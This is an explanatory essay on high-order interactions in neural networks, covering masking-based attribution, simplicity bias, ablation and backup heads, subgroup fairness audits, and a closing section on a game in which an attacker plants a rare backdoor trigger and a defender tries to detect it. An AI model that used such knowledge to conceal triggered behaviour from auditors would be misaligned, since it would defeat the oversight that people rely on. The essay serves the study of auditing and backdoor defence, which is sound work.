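On short reviews, almost nothing is left to explain after pairs. On short HotpotQA inputs, interactions of three and four sentences add 21 percentage points, which fits the task, because answers can require up to three sentences. Even SPEX leaves 13% unexplained there and 42% on DROP. Random noise probably accounts for little of this remainder, because the same masked text should give nearly the same score each time. The remainder could consist of many small interactions, a few of high order, or both.

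### ProxySPEX and the subset rate

Running a large model tens of thousands of times per text takes a lot of compute. *ProxySPEX* (Butler, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) reached the same accuracy with about a tenth as many runs.

ProxySPEX masks words at random, records the model's scores, and fits gradient-boosted trees to them. This standard method adds up many small decision trees, each correcting the errors of the earlier ones.

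Next, ProxySPEX converts the trees exactly into Fourier coefficients. If a tree predicts 5 when a word is kept and 1 when it is removed, the average, 3, is the constant term, and half the difference, 2, is the word's coefficient. Applying this rule at every split gives the coefficients for larger sets of words. ProxySPEX keeps only the largest coefficients and can refit their values to the recorded scores. In two of the tasks, about 200 coefficients were enough.

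A tree splits on one word at a time, so it finds a high-order interaction most easily if smaller subsets of the same words also matter, as in the staircases described earlier. To check whether models behave this way, Butler and colleagues defined what they call the direct subset rate. They list the largest coefficients, remove one member at a time from each set, and count how many of the resulting smaller sets are also on the list. Their example has four sets, including the empty set, which stands for the constant term:

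| Set on the list | Sets missing one member | Share on the list |
|---|---|---|
| empty | none | 1 (by convention) |
| {1} | empty | 1 |
| {2} | empty | 1 |
| {1, 3} | {1} and {3} | ½ |

The rate is the average of the last column, 7/8.

On 20 samples from the sentiment task and an image-captioning task, the rate was above 80% for every list length tested. SPEX, the method used to find the interactions, does not assume that large interactions have large subsets, so the test did not presuppose its result.

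The 80% figure alone is weaker evidence than it seems, because single words automatically score 100%. A list of the constant term, 90 single words and ten isolated sets of five words would score 90%. Stronger evidence comes from the share of listed sets that can be built up one word at a time without leaving the list. This was nearly 100% on both tasks, so few of the large interactions can have been isolated. An even stricter measure, which requires every subset to be on the list, fell somewhat as the lists grew but remained high.

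ProxySPEX, which accounts for interactions, also predicted more accurately than a linear model that scores each word separately, by about 15 to 25% on average across four datasets. More runs did not close the gap, because the linear model's accuracy levelled off. Removing the words or image patches that ProxySPEX ranked as most important changed the output over 20% more than removing those the linear model ranked as most important.

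### What masking can miss

The subset rates come from few samples and two small models, the DistilBERT sentiment classifier and CLIP, which matches images to captions. Neither model generates text, and the high rates may not carry over to a large language model solving a harder problem.

The interactions also had to explain only 90% of the variance, so a single isolated interaction could account for the other 10%. Its coefficient would then be 0.32 standard deviations of the score, and masking any one of its words would move the score by 0.63 standard deviations.

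The unexplained 10% can include even larger effects if they depend on rare combinations of words. Random masks keep ten particular words together in only one of 1,024 copies, so a model's score could rise by ten standard deviations whenever all ten were present, and the effect would still fit within that 10%.

The algorithms can also miss interactions. Kang and colleagues warn that SPEX can fail if many interactions are large. Butler and colleagues tested gradient-boosted trees on an artificial function made of ten isolated five-way interactions, and the trees did poorly. No single word in such an interaction improves the prediction by itself, so the tree-building algorithm has no basis for choosing the first split.

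A more basic difficulty is that masking can create lower-order interactions that the underlying rule lacks. Suppose a prompt contains three bits and a model correctly reports their parity. It needs to see all three, so its score for the right answer might be 1 when all three are present and 0 otherwise. In terms of the masks, this score is

⅛(1 + m₁)(1 + m₂)(1 + m₃),

where m is +1 for a bit that stays and −1 for one that the researcher masks. Multiplying this out gives a coefficient of ⅛ for every one of the eight subsets. The subset rate would be 100%, although no pair of the bits gives any information about the parity. A high rate therefore does not rule out a parity-like rule.

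### Larger models and internal components

Lou, Yan and colleagues (2026) applied a related masking method to newer open models, including Qwen3-8B and Gemma-3-12B, in *Cross-LLM Consistency in Inference*. They describe each interaction as an AND, which takes effect if all its words are present, or an OR, which takes effect if at least one is. A prompt typically had 50 to 150 interactions of noticeable size. Interactions shared by two models tended to be of low order, while those found in only one model were of higher order and had positive and negative effects that largely cancelled.

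Lou and colleagues take this cancellation as a sign of noise. That may often be right, but a real high-order rule can also produce it. For example, the XOR of two words equals their OR minus their AND, so when both words are present, the OR and AND effects cancel exactly.

The results also depend on what researchers mask. Butler and colleagues switched off attention heads in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct while it answered history questions. In deeper layers, interactions between heads, especially those in the same layer, accounted for more of the change in accuracy. *Do ResNets Route?* (2026) switched off every combination of internal branches in two image-recognition networks. Five-branch interactions had the most total weight in the smaller network, and ten-branch interactions had the most in the larger one. These figures are not comparable with those from SPEX because the calculation used AND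 terms, which Kang and colleagues note can amplify small variations. They do show that a low-order response to words does not necessarily mean that a network's parts work independently.

### The order in which models learn interactions

Networks tend to learn low-order patterns first. In *Neural networks trained with SGD learn distributions of increasing complexity*, Refinetti, Ingrosso and Goldt (2022) found that image classifiers first use averages and pairwise correlations, and only later use higher-order statistics.

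Two studies extended this to language models in 2024. In *Neural Networks Learn Statistics of Increasing Complexity*, Belrose, Pope and colleagues proved that the frequencies of short token sequences play the same role for text that averages and correlations play for images. They then generated random text that matched ordinary text only in the frequencies of single tokens, or only in the frequencies of neighbouring pairs.

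During training, the Pythia models' loss on the single-token text reached an early low point before their loss on the pair text did. Both losses then rose as the models' predictions came to rely on richer structure. In larger models, both later fell again, probably because those models had learned to infer the statistics from the preceding text.

Rende, Gerace and colleagues (2024), in *A distributional simplicity bias in the learning dynamics of transformers*, studied interactions beyond pairs by building copies of a text dataset that keep interactions only up to a chosen order. They used a simplified transformer whose attention depends only on position and which squares its activations between layers. Squaring multiplies the inputs together, so a model with n layers can represent interactions only up to order 2^(n−1) + 1.

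Rende and colleagues trained models with two, four and six layers on TinyStories, a collection of simple children's stories. These models can capture interactions up to orders 3, 9 and 33, respectively. The researchers then used each model to rewrite stories by repeatedly replacing words. The two-layer model's output includes the phrase "He was very hungry lion the with not could play the ball".

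Finally, they trained an ordinary BERT-style transformer on the original stories and measured its loss on each copy. The losses were almost the same for about the first 6,000 steps. The loss on the order-3 copy hardly changed after 10,000 steps. The loss on the order-9 copy stopped falling at about 30,000 steps, while the loss on the order-33 copy was still falling at 100,000. A small GPT-style model showed a similar sequence.

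The figure of 33 is an upper limit, and most of the interactions in that copy may be of much lower order. The higher-order copies also came from deeper models, which may have imitated the stories better in other ways. Rende and colleagues add that their word-replacement procedure may have left unwanted correlations in the copies.

Lower-order interactions can often approximate a high-order rule, though not a pure parity. When Rende and colleagues generated artificial data from four-way interactions alone, their three-layer model first learned the best pairwise approximation, then the best three-way one, and then the full rule. Learning low orders first does not prove that high-order interactions develop from low-order ones.

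### The bias towards low sensitivity

Transformers are also biased towards functions whose output rarely changes when one input bit flips. A function's average sensitivity is the number of bits whose flip would change the output, averaged over all inputs. It equals the sum of the bits' influences and, for a function with values ±1, the average order of the Fourier terms, weighted by their squared coefficients. A bias towards low sensitivity is therefore also a bias against high-order functions. Three-bit majority, from the first section, has an average sensitivity of ¾ × 1 + ¼ × 3 = 1.5, while a parity of k bits has an average sensitivity of k.

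*Simplicity Bias in Transformers and their Ability to Learn Sparse Boolean Functions* (2022) gave early experimental evidence of this bias. *Why are Sensitive Functions Hard for Transformers?* (2024) proved that when a transformer fits a highly sensitive function, a small change to its weights can raise the loss sharply.

Kövér, Butoi and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the Parameter Space Geometry of Transformers Encoding Boolean Functions*, studied transformers with random weights. Attention averages over all positions, so the effect of any one bit shrinks as the input gets longer. A later step that rescales the activations can amplify the effect, but large amplification is rare with random weights. Kövér and colleagues proved that, for long enough inputs, almost every such transformer has many inputs on which flipping any single bit leaves the output unchanged. A parity has no such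 inputs, even if it depends on only a few bits, so a random transformer almost never computes one.

The theorem applies only to very long inputs and to weights before training. It also rules out a function that copies the first bit, yet transformers reliably learn that function at moderate lengths. The theorem therefore does not mean that transformers can't learn a sparse parity in practice, and Barak and colleagues trained a transformer that learned one. However, Kövér and colleagues found that the bias persisted after training, and their transformers failed to learn the parity of all the input bits.

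Noisy data strengthens the bias toward low-order interactions. If each input bit has a 10% chance of being wrong, the best prediction from the noisy bits multiplies every term of order k by 0.8^k, so a single-bit term keeps 80% of its size and a five-bit term keeps 33%. *Trapped by simplicity* (2026) reports that transformers trained on such data generally fail to recover the true function when the best noisy prediction has lower sensitivity than that function. Text contains many errors and omissions, so a language model may often learn a lower-order approximation.

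### A three-way dependence with no lower-order trace

Language models can nevertheless rely on a dependence that lower-order tests of the answer would miss. Arora, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Causal and Interpretable Structures in LLM Compositional Tasks*, changed the values of words instead of masking them. Their prompts say that a conference runs between two dates, such as January 13 and March 13, and that this is the same length of time as between May 13 and a date the model must complete. If the three months are A, B and C, the answer is

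D = C + B − A (mod 12).

When the three months are chosen independently at random, knowing any two of them leaves all 12 answers equally likely. Llama-3.1-8B ranked the right month first 62% of the time and in its top three 85% of the time. Guessing would put it in the top three 25% of the time.

Arora and colleagues averaged the activations for the final word over many combinations of months to separate the parts that depend on one month, on a pair of months, and on all three jointly. From about layer 18 of 32, the three-way part was organised by the answer. Removing it from those layers sharply lowered accuracy, and keeping only this part and the overall average gave better accuracy than the unmodified model. The model therefore relied on an order-three interaction. The researchers repeated the experiments with hours, weekdays and musical notes, and with six other models of up to 24 billion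 parameters.

An inspector could still have found a clue in the earlier layers. Around layer 15, the model relied on a part of the activations that depended on A and B and was organised by the gap between them. Removing this part prevented the three-way part from forming later. So the model computes the answer in two steps, each combining two quantities. Other pairs of months produced equally orderly patterns that the model hardly used, so finding a pairwise pattern would not have been enough to identify the right step.

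Dependences like this are probably common wherever a model does arithmetic or logic with values from its prompt. A model is much less likely to have learned a dependence on, say, ten variables with no lower-order correlations in its training data and no simpler intermediate steps. Gradient descent would need an enormous amount of computation to find it, and both noise and the bias towards low sensitivity would make it harder to learn. None of these studies found such a dependence in a language model, but the masking methods would probably have missed one.

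## Does running and altering a model reveal what correlations miss?

An inspector who can choose a model's inputs can often find structure that correlations miss. Suppose a network computes the parity of three unknown bits among 50. Correlations with single bits or pairs don't reveal which bits matter, but the inspector can run the network on any one input, then flip each of the 50 bits separately and run it again. Exactly three flips change the output, so 51 runs identify the bits. For a parity of ten bits among 1,000, the inspector needs 1,001 runs, whereas checking every group of ten would take more than 10²³ tests.

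Flipping one input bit and comparing the outputs reveals that bit's effect. The other bits stay fixed, so they cannot cancel the effect as they do in a correlation.

Flipping bits can still identify the relevant ones when the network makes some errors. If the network gets the parity right on only 90% of inputs, flipping a relevant bit changes the output at least 80% of the time, and flipping an irrelevant bit changes it at most 20% of the time. Repeating the test from 30 random inputs would almost always separate the relevant bits from the irrelevant ones.

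### Influence

The influence of a bit is the probability that flipping it changes the output on a random input. Each relevant bit of a parity has an influence of 1. For the majority function on three bits, flipping a bit changes the output only if the other two bits disagree, so each bit has an influence of ½.

Influence also has a Fourier form, which *Making Sense Of Distributed Representations With Activation Spectroscopy* (Reing, Ver Steeg and Galstyan, 2025) uses to compare methods of ranking variables. For a function with values ±1, a bit's influence is the sum of the squared coefficients of every term that contains it. In three-bit majority, x₁ appears in ½x₁ and −½x₁x₂x₃, so its influence is ¼ + ¼ = ½. Because influence includes terms of all orders, while a correlation measures only one term, flipping a variable can detect its effect even if it appears only in high-order terms.

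### Parity and conjunction

Flipping a variable can fail to reveal its effect if it rarely changes the output. For example, a conjunction of k conditions outputs +1 only if all k relevant bits are +1, and otherwise outputs −1. It therefore outputs +1 on a fraction 2^(−k) of random inputs. Flipping one relevant bit changes the output only if the other k − 1 are all +1, so each relevant bit has an influence of 2^(−(k−1)). The next table compares the two functions for k = 20.

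| | Parity of 20 bits | Conjunction of 20 bits |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs with output +1 | 1 in 2 | 1 in 1,048,576 |
| Correlation of one relevant bit with the output | 0 | 0.000002 |
| Influence of each relevant bit | 1 | 1 in 524,288 |

The parity's output changes constantly but has no low-order correlation with the input bits. The conjunction does have low-order terms, but they are tiny, and an inspector trying random inputs will need about a million runs to see it fire once. From an input on which it fires, the inspector can then find the relevant bits by flipping each bit once, since every relevant flip turns the output off. Having one example of a rare behaviour therefore makes an auditor's job much easier.

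The OSSS inequality limits the other ways a function can escape detection by bit flips. Blanc, Docter and colleagues (2026), in *Proof of the Aaronson–Ambainis Conjecture*, state it for yes-or-no functions that can be evaluated by checking at most D bits, where the choice of each bit may depend on the values of earlier ones. If the answer is yes on a fraction μ of inputs, some bit has an influence of at least 4μ(1 − μ)/D. With D = 20 and equally common answers, flipping that bit changes the answer on at least 5% of inputs, so flipping it on 100 random inputs would miss the effect less than 1% of the time. If yes is rare, the guaranteed influence is close to zero.

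A similar guarantee now covers graded outputs, such as a model's confidence. In *A proof of the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture*, Turturean (2026) proves that any function f with values between −1 and 1 and terms of order at most d has a variable with influence at least c·Var(f)^(5/2)/d⁶. Here c is a constant, and a variable's influence is the average squared change in the output after flipping it. Turturean found the proof with the help of an unreleased Anthropic model.

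The guarantee is weak in practice. For a three-bit parity, where each bit has an influence of 1, a version for outputs between 0 and 1 guarantees an influence of only about 3 × 10⁻⁸. The theorem matters because the bound shrinks only polynomially with the order, so the largest influence cannot fall exponentially unless the output also becomes nearly constant.

### Searching for the combination

Influence shows which variables matter but not how they combine. An algorithm that Oded Goldreich and Leonid Levin published in 1989 for cryptography can find the combination. Eyal Kushilevitz and Yishay Mansour soon generalised it to functions with several large Fourier coefficients, as *Finding Significant Fourier Coefficients* (2016) recounts. Their version finds every subset of bits whose coefficient is at least θ in size.

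Rubinfeld and Peng's MIT course notes, *Lecture 18* (2026), present the algorithm as a search through a tree. The first branching decides whether x₁ belongs to the subset, the second decides whether x₂ does, and so on. Each of the 2^n end points is therefore one subset. At every branch, the algorithm estimates the sum of the squared coefficients of all the subsets further along. If the estimate is below ¾θ², it abandons the branch, because no subset there is likely to have a coefficient as large as θ. All the squared coefficients add up to 1, so only about 1/θ² branches can survive at each level, and the search visits on the order of n/θ² branches in total.

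For the three-bit parity among 50 bits, one branch at each level has a sum of 1 and the other has a sum of 0. The algorithm checks about 100 branches, although there are about 10¹⁵ subsets.

To estimate a sum after choosing which of the first k bits to include, the algorithm draws two random settings of the first k bits and combines each with the same random values for the remaining bits. It runs the function on both inputs, then multiplies the two outputs together and by the parity of the chosen bits in each setting. Any parity of the shared bits appears twice and cancels, so the average over many such draws approximates the required sum.

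This step requires the inspector to choose the inputs, because two random 50-bit examples share their last 25 bits only about once in 34 million pairs. Rubinfeld and Peng note that nobody knows an efficient way to find the large coefficients from random examples alone. Such a method would solve the noisy parity problem, whose difficulty cryptographers rely on.

*A near-optimal Quadratic Goldreich-Levin algorithm* (2025) gives the complexity of one version as n·log n times a polynomial in 1/θ. The formula does not include the number of bits in the subset, so a parity of 20 bits is about as easy to find as a parity of two. The 20-bit conjunction is again much harder, because all its coefficients except the constant term have a size of 1/524,288, which makes 1/θ² about 270 billion.

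The algorithm has found a parity inside a trained network. *Interpreting Training Aspects of Deep-Learned Error-Correcting Codes* (2023) describes tests on a network that encodes messages to survive transmission errors. There were 2¹⁰⁰ possible messages, and the researchers used up to 800 queries. One of the network's three output blocks computed a parity, and the estimate for that block settled quickly. This was a favourable case because the inputs were independent bits.

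### Ablation and activation patching

Altering a component of a network, such as a neuron or an attention head, is the counterpart of flipping a bit. Ablation replaces the component's output with zero, with its average, or with its value on some other input. Activation patching runs the model on two prompts, a normal one and an altered one that calls for a different answer, and copies the component's activations from one run into the other. *The Curse of Multiple Mediators* (Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes noising, which copies activations from the altered run into the normal run, from denoising, which does the reverse.

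These methods test reliance directly, but researchers usually start from only two states, with every component normal or every component altered. For a parity, the starting point makes no difference, because any single flip changes the output. For other functions it can decide the result. Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models*, separate three ways in which components A and B can combine:

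| Combination | Altering A in the normal run | Restoring A in the altered run |
|---|---|---|
| AND (the output needs both) | large effect | no effect |
| OR (either is enough) | no effect | large effect |
| ADDER (their effects add up) | partial effect | partial effect |

Most methods for finding the components behind a behaviour use noising, so they can miss components joined by an OR. In GPT-2, Chen and colleagues found that OR connections came almost exclusively from components with the same function, as one would expect of spare copies.

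When any one of several copies can produce a behaviour (an OR), the behaviour disappears only if every copy is removed, so failure is a conjunction. An inspector could try removing every combination of components, but the smallest GPT-2 has 144 attention heads, which make 10,296 pairs and about 9 × 10¹⁵ groups of eleven.

Altering several components can also have less effect than altering one. Reing and colleagues adapted the Goldreich-Levin search to look for groups of neurons in RoBERTa, a language model they used to classify the emotion in a sentence. For a sentence about a horror podcast, altering neuron 700 in layer 10 changed the classification. Altering neurons 436, 700 and 744 together did not, because the changes to 436 and 744 offset the change to 700. Mismatches between single neurons and groups occurred in only 0.96% of cases.

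### Backup heads in GPT-2

McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues showed in *The Hydra Effect* (2023) that a language model can compensate for a missing part. When they ablated one attention layer in a seven-billion-parameter model, a later attention layer contributed more to the answer. As a result, a layer's direct contribution to the output was a poor guide to how much removing it would hurt.

In the best-studied case, GPT-2 small completes sentences such as "Mary and John went to the store; John gave a drink to". Three attention heads, called name movers, help to write "Mary", and earlier researchers had identified eight backup heads. In *Conditional Co-Ablation*, Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) measured the margin, the model's score for the right name minus its score for the other name.

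The intact model had a margin of 2.57. Removing all three name movers lowered it by only 0.28, while the direct contribution of the eight backups rose from 0.57 to 1.68. Removing the backups as well lowered the margin by 1.9 times the sum of the heads' separate effects. When Gong and colleagues removed the name movers but held the backups at their normal outputs, the margin fell by a further 0.57, so the backups' response caused part of the recovery.

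A backup component can have no visible effect until another component fails. Suppose component A outputs 1, component B outputs the amount by which A falls short of 1, and the model adds the two outputs. In the intact model, B outputs 0 and removing it changes nothing, as with a component that has no function. Gong and colleagues prove that scores based on each component's activation, gradient and single-ablation effect in the intact model cannot always distinguish a backup from a component with no function.

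Their own method first removes a known set of components, then looks for others whose ablation has a larger effect than before. With the three name movers removed, it ranked the documented backups above other heads with an AUC of 0.94, compared with 0.67 for the best method that used only the intact model. When they removed other sets of three heads whose loss did similar damage, the AUC fell to about 0.40, so the result depended on which heads were missing.

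The method greatly reduces searching because researchers don't have to measure each interaction separately. With three heads removed, a candidate could take part in seven interactions with them: three pairs, three triples and one group of four. The change in the candidate's effect is the sum of all seven. However, interactions with opposite signs could cancel in that sum, and the inspector must already know which components to remove first. In 11 of 12 further tests, the method's ranking agreed with measured compensation, but the average rank correlation across the 12 was only 0.12.

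Vaidyanathan and colleagues found a stranger interaction in the same model. Altering the 26 heads that earlier work had linked to the task lowered the margin by 4.75, but altering all 144 heads lowered it by only 3.68. The other 118 heads helped when the 26 were working but pushed towards the wrong name when those 26 were altered, so no single number could describe the importance of the 118.

The direction of patching mattered just as much. Altering one name mover head in the normal run (noising) caused a loss of 0.29, while restoring it in the altered run (denoising) caused a gain of 2.58. Among all the heads, it would rank twelfth by noising alone but first by denoising alone.

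*Language Impairment as a Lens onto Large Language Models* (2026) reports 50 groups of two or more heads whose joint removal impaired a model in a chosen way. No single head in any group was enough to cause the impairment, largely because the researchers had pruned each group until it contained little that was unnecessary. Restoring the removed heads was a better test. On a set of short questions, restoring the whole group recovered at least half of the lost answers in 39 of 41 cases, while restoring the best single head they tried did so in 10.

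### Backups or counterweights?

A model can seem to compensate for a removed component even if no dormant part switches on. Suppose one component adds 3 to the right answer's score and a second always subtracts half of whatever the first adds, for a net effect of 1.5. Removing the first component also removes the subtraction, so the score falls by only 1.5 rather than 3. The second component has followed the same rule throughout.

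Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that this is the usual explanation. In four language models with seven to nine billion parameters, they found one or two neurons that carried about half of the signal for whether a statement was true. They then weakened that signal gradually instead of deleting it. Within the normal range of activations, 68 of 81 later components responded roughly linearly, and 52 of those opposed the signal. A dormant backup would more likely have stayed flat up to some threshold and then risen.

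If they are right, an inspector could find much of this compensation with small, natural changes to a working model. But they studied one true-or-false task and chose the 81 components because their weights promoted or suppressed words about truth. Both mechanisms may also be present at once. *When Bigger Becomes Brittle* (2026) describes removing ten attention heads from Pythia-410M, one after another. The backup heads' net response grew, while suppression by other heads fell towards zero.

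### Choosing what to alter

An inspector needs a list of variables before flipping any of them. A network's neurons form such a list, but a feature may be spread over many neurons, and one neuron may contribute to many features. Ablating that neuron then partly changes several features without completely removing any of them.

Text has no fixed list of bits. The masking methods described earlier treat the words of one text as bits, but a model may respond to the language of a message, the date it implies or the writer's apparent profession. There is no single way to flip one of these conditions, and rewriting a message to change one often changes others.

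Leaving a condition off the list misleads the auditor more for some functions than for others. If a model's output is the parity of three conditions and the auditor has thought of only two, flipping either of those two still changes the output. But if the model acts only when all three hold, and the third is false in every test prompt, flipping the other two changes nothing, and the auditor would wrongly conclude that they are irrelevant.

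The choice of replacement also affects which parts of the model appear important. Vaidyanathan and colleagues tried two kinds of altered prompt on GPT-2's name task. One early head ranked second in importance when the altered prompt used unrelated names, but dropped out of the top 26 when the altered prompt swapped the two names. In the swapped case, the original and altered prompts both contained a repeated name for the head to detect.

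Some alterations also put the model in states that never occur in use. Ahmad and colleagues found that setting a neuron to zero often pushed it outside its natural range, by an amount that varied between prompts. The Goldreich-Levin algorithm has the same problem, since most random settings of a layer's neurons correspond to no real input. Reing and colleagues avoided this by counting only patterns that occur in the data, but this loses much of the advantage of choosing inputs, because two recorded patterns will rarely agree on half of their neurons.

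Natural patterns can also be consistent with more than one computation. In an example from Reing and colleagues, only four of the 32 possible settings of five variables ever occur. x₁ and x₂ take all four combinations of values, x₃ and x₄ always equal the product x₁x₂, and x₅ is always +1. The output equals x₃, so it also equals x₄, the product x₁x₂ and the product of all five variables. Reing and colleagues prefer the simplest description, which is a sensible summary of the data but does not show what the network computes. Flipping x₃ alone would test whether the network relies on it, but only by creating a pattern that never occurs in use.

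## What can an audit establish about high-order structure?

An audit can rule out only the structures that its tests would have detected. No known efficient method finds every subgroup that a decision rule mistreats, or every input on which a model departs from its normal behaviour. But an auditor who can learn the same kind of function as the model, or trace how the model reaches an answer, can find much that correlations miss. Published audits of language models have missed both planted behaviours and real incidents, reportedly because of limited access, incomplete searches and wrong guesses about what to look for. No report attributes a failure to high-order structure, but the auditors were not looking for it.

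### Acceptance by XOR

Kearns, Neel and colleagues (2017), in *Preventing Fairness Gerrymandering*, describe a decision rule that accepts only black men and white women. In their example, race and sex are independent and evenly split, which gives these acceptance rates:

| | Men | Women | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 100% | 0% | 50% |
| White | 0% | 100% | 50% |
| All | 50% | 50% | 50% |

If a decision rule is the XOR of gender and race, an auditor who compares men with women, or black people with white people, sees no difference. Such a rule can arise without anyone designing it. Kearns and colleagues found similar but less extreme fairness violations after applying standard machine learning methods to real data.

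With two attributes, the auditor can check all four combinations, but the number of combinations grows quickly. If a subgroup consists of everyone who has all the attributes on some list, sixty yes-or-no attributes define about a billion billion subgroups. The main problem is the computation needed to check every subgroup, rather than collecting enough data. A sample of about 9,000 people is enough to estimate, for all these subgroups at once, the share of the population that belongs to the subgroup and gets accepted, to within five percentage points.

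### Auditing as learning

Kearns and colleagues prove that searching for a mistreated subgroup is equivalent to a learning problem. They measure a violation by multiplying the subgroup's size, as a share of the population, by the gap between its acceptance rate and the overall rate. Suppose the rule accepts half of all people, and someone tries to predict its decisions by guessing "accepted" for members of the subgroup and "rejected" for everyone else. The accuracy of these guesses is

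½ + 2 × size × gap.

For men, the size is ½ and the gap is 0, so the accuracy is 50%. For black men, the size is ¼ and the gap is ½, so the accuracy is 75%. If a subgroup's acceptance rate is below average, the opposite guesses do better than chance.

Finding a mistreated subgroup therefore means finding a simple rule that predicts the decisions better than guessing, a problem called weak agnostic learning. It is "weak" because a small advantage over guessing is enough, and "agnostic" because no rule in the chosen class has to fit perfectly. The problem is computationally hard in the worst case, even for simple classes such as conjunctions of attributes. *Distribution-Specific Auditing For Subgroup Fairness* (2024) shows that auditing remains hard even if the auditor only has to report whether a harmed subgroup exists.

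The equivalence also means that any learning method that works on a particular dataset can audit decisions on that dataset. Kearns and colleagues used linear regression to search for violations in data on crime in different communities. They considered every subgroup that a threshold on a weighted sum of 18 protected attributes can define.

Finding nothing in such a search proves little. On the XOR rule above, linear regression would give both attributes a weight of zero, so the search would find nothing. Yet a threshold on a weighted sum can single out black men, so the search would miss a subgroup in the class it is meant to cover. Stronger guarantees are possible for some well-behaved distributions. According to *Distribution-Specific Auditing For Subgroup Fairness*, an auditor can test whether the data has the required form and, if it does, certify that no subgroup in the class suffers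 significant harm.

Weighting violations by subgroup size creates another blind spot. Suppose the rule is a parity of seven independent, evenly split attributes. Every subgroup defined by six or fewer of them has an acceptance rate of 50%. A subgroup defined by all seven has a rate of 0% or 100%, but it contains only one person in 128, so its weighted violation is 1/128 × ½, or about 0.004. An auditor who tolerates violations of up to 0.005 would pass the rule, even though the seven attributes completely determine who is accepted.

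The auditor could catch this rule by adding parities to the list of subgroups. The people with an even number of the seven attributes make up half the population, and the rule accepts either all or none of them, so the violation is 0.25. But if the auditor added every conceivable subgroup, every imperfect classifier would fail, because, as Kearns and colleagues point out, any such classifier is unfair to the group of people it misclassifies. The auditor therefore has to choose a limited class of subgroups in advance, and the audit's conclusion applies only to that class.

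### Calibration within groups

If the auditor knows what happened to each person, they can also compare a model's predictions with outcomes. A model is calibrated if, among people to whom it gives a 70% chance of some outcome, about 70% have that outcome. Multicalibration requires the same within every group in a chosen collection.

Gopalan, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Low-Degree Multicalibration*, define a series of weaker tests. Let f(x) be the predicted probability for person x, let y be 1 if the outcome occurs and 0 if it doesn't, and let c(x) be 1 for members of a group and 0 for everyone else. The test of degree k requires the average of

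c(x) · f(x)^j · (y − f(x))

to be close to zero for every group and for every whole number j from 0 to k − 1. At degree one, which computer scientists call multiaccuracy, the average prediction in each group must match the average outcome.

The degree of an audit counts powers of the prediction. Its order, the number of attributes it considers jointly, depends on the collection of groups. An audit that uses only single-attribute groups is a formal version of low-order inspection, and it can miss large errors at any degree. Suppose the outcome is the XOR of race and sex, and a model predicts 50% for everyone. Outcomes also average 50% in each of the four single-attribute groups, so the model passes at every degree, and even under full multicalibration, although race and sex together predict the outcome perfectly. Adding black men as a group exposes the error at degree one, where the average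 is ¼ × ½ = 0.125.

Checking single-attribute groups works better in the reverse case, where the model predicts a high-order pattern that the outcomes don't have. Suppose outcomes are coin flips, and the model predicts 100% for black men and white women and 0% for everyone else. The model passes at degree one, since predictions and outcomes both average 50% in every single-attribute group. The degree-two test multiplies the error by the prediction, which already contains the XOR. The average for men is ¼ × 1 × (½ − 1) = −0.125, so the model fails. An auditor who checks only single attributes can therefore catch a model that wrongly relies on a high-order pattern, but not a model that omits a real one.

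The example agrees with a general result by Gopalan and colleagues that a model that passes at degree two cannot be overconfident within any of the chosen groups, whereas a model that passes only at degree one can. The low-degree tests also need much less data when there are many possible outcomes, because the number of examples they need grows polynomially with the number of outcomes, while the number needed for full multicalibration grows exponentially.

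### Could an auditor find whatever training found?

Gradient descent found the structure with a feasible amount of data and computation, which is some reason to think an auditor with the same resources could find it too. The auditor could at least repeat the training, but this would produce a second network that is just as hard to understand as the first. The argument therefore works only if the auditor can learn something by comparing the two networks.

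Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, analyse a precise version of this problem. They define a game between an attacker, who changes a function's behaviour on a rare input, and a defender, who tries to notice:

1. The attacker chooses a distribution of inputs and a function f from a known class.
2. A random draw from that distribution selects one input, the trigger.
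3. The attacker chooses a second function f* from the same class. It must differ from f on the trigger, but on no more than a fraction ε of all inputs.
4. With equal probability, the defender receives either f and an ordinary random input, or f* and the trigger, and must decide which.

The defender sees the function's full description and can run it on other inputs. A class of functions is efficiently defendable if a polynomial-time defender can win almost every time, as long as ε is small enough.

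Christiano and colleagues prove that any class of functions that can be efficiently learned from random examples is also efficiently defendable. The defender runs the original function on a sample of inputs, learns a new function from the results, and compares the two on the suspicious input. It repeats this with fresh samples and reports a trigger if most of the new functions disagree with the original on that input.

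With ε = 0.0001, a sample of 2,000 inputs has at most a 20% chance of containing any input on which f and f* differ. Most samples from f* are so identical to samples from f, and a function learned from them will usually behave on the trigger as f would. This gives the optimistic argument some support, because the ability to learn a kind of function also helps an auditor detect exceptions to it.

The converse is false, because some classes are easy to defend but hard to learn. One example from Christiano and colleagues starts with functions that give random answers and changes the answer on a single input. No efficient algorithm can learn the random answers. But the function's description lists the changed input separately, so the defender only has to check whether the suspicious input is the one listed. The proof uses an idealised model in which every program can consult the same random function.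 They conjecture that ordinary pseudorandom functions would work too, but they know of no natural class that is defendable but not learnable.

Decision trees are a more natural case in which defence is at least faster than learning. A decision tree checks one input bit after another until it reaches a leaf, which gives the answer. To detect a trigger, the defender runs the tree once and counts how many bits it checks. If a tree has 1,000 leaves and the inputs are uniformly random, the chance that it checks 20 or more bits is at most 1,000/2²⁰, or about 0.1%.

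Suppose the original tree checks d bits of the trigger and the altered tree checks d′. The two trees then disagree on every input that matches the trigger on all the bits either tree checks, which is at least a fraction 2^−(d+d′) of all inputs. If they disagree on no more than about one input in a trillion (2⁻⁴⁰), d + d′ must be at least 40, so at least one of the trees checks 20 or more bits. The original tree rarely checks that many, because the trigger is a random input. A path that checks 20 or more bits therefore indicates that the tree has been altered.

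Christiano and colleagues call this a mechanistic defence because it uses how the function computes its answer. For models that misbehave because of their ordinary training, they consider such defences more promising than defences based on learning. The attacker in the game must handle a random trigger, but a trained network's unwanted behaviour comes from its architecture and data. An auditor who trains a second network in the same way may therefore reproduce the behaviour, and the two networks will then agree on the suspicious input. The defender in the game is also given the suspicious input, while an auditor assessing a model before release has to find it.

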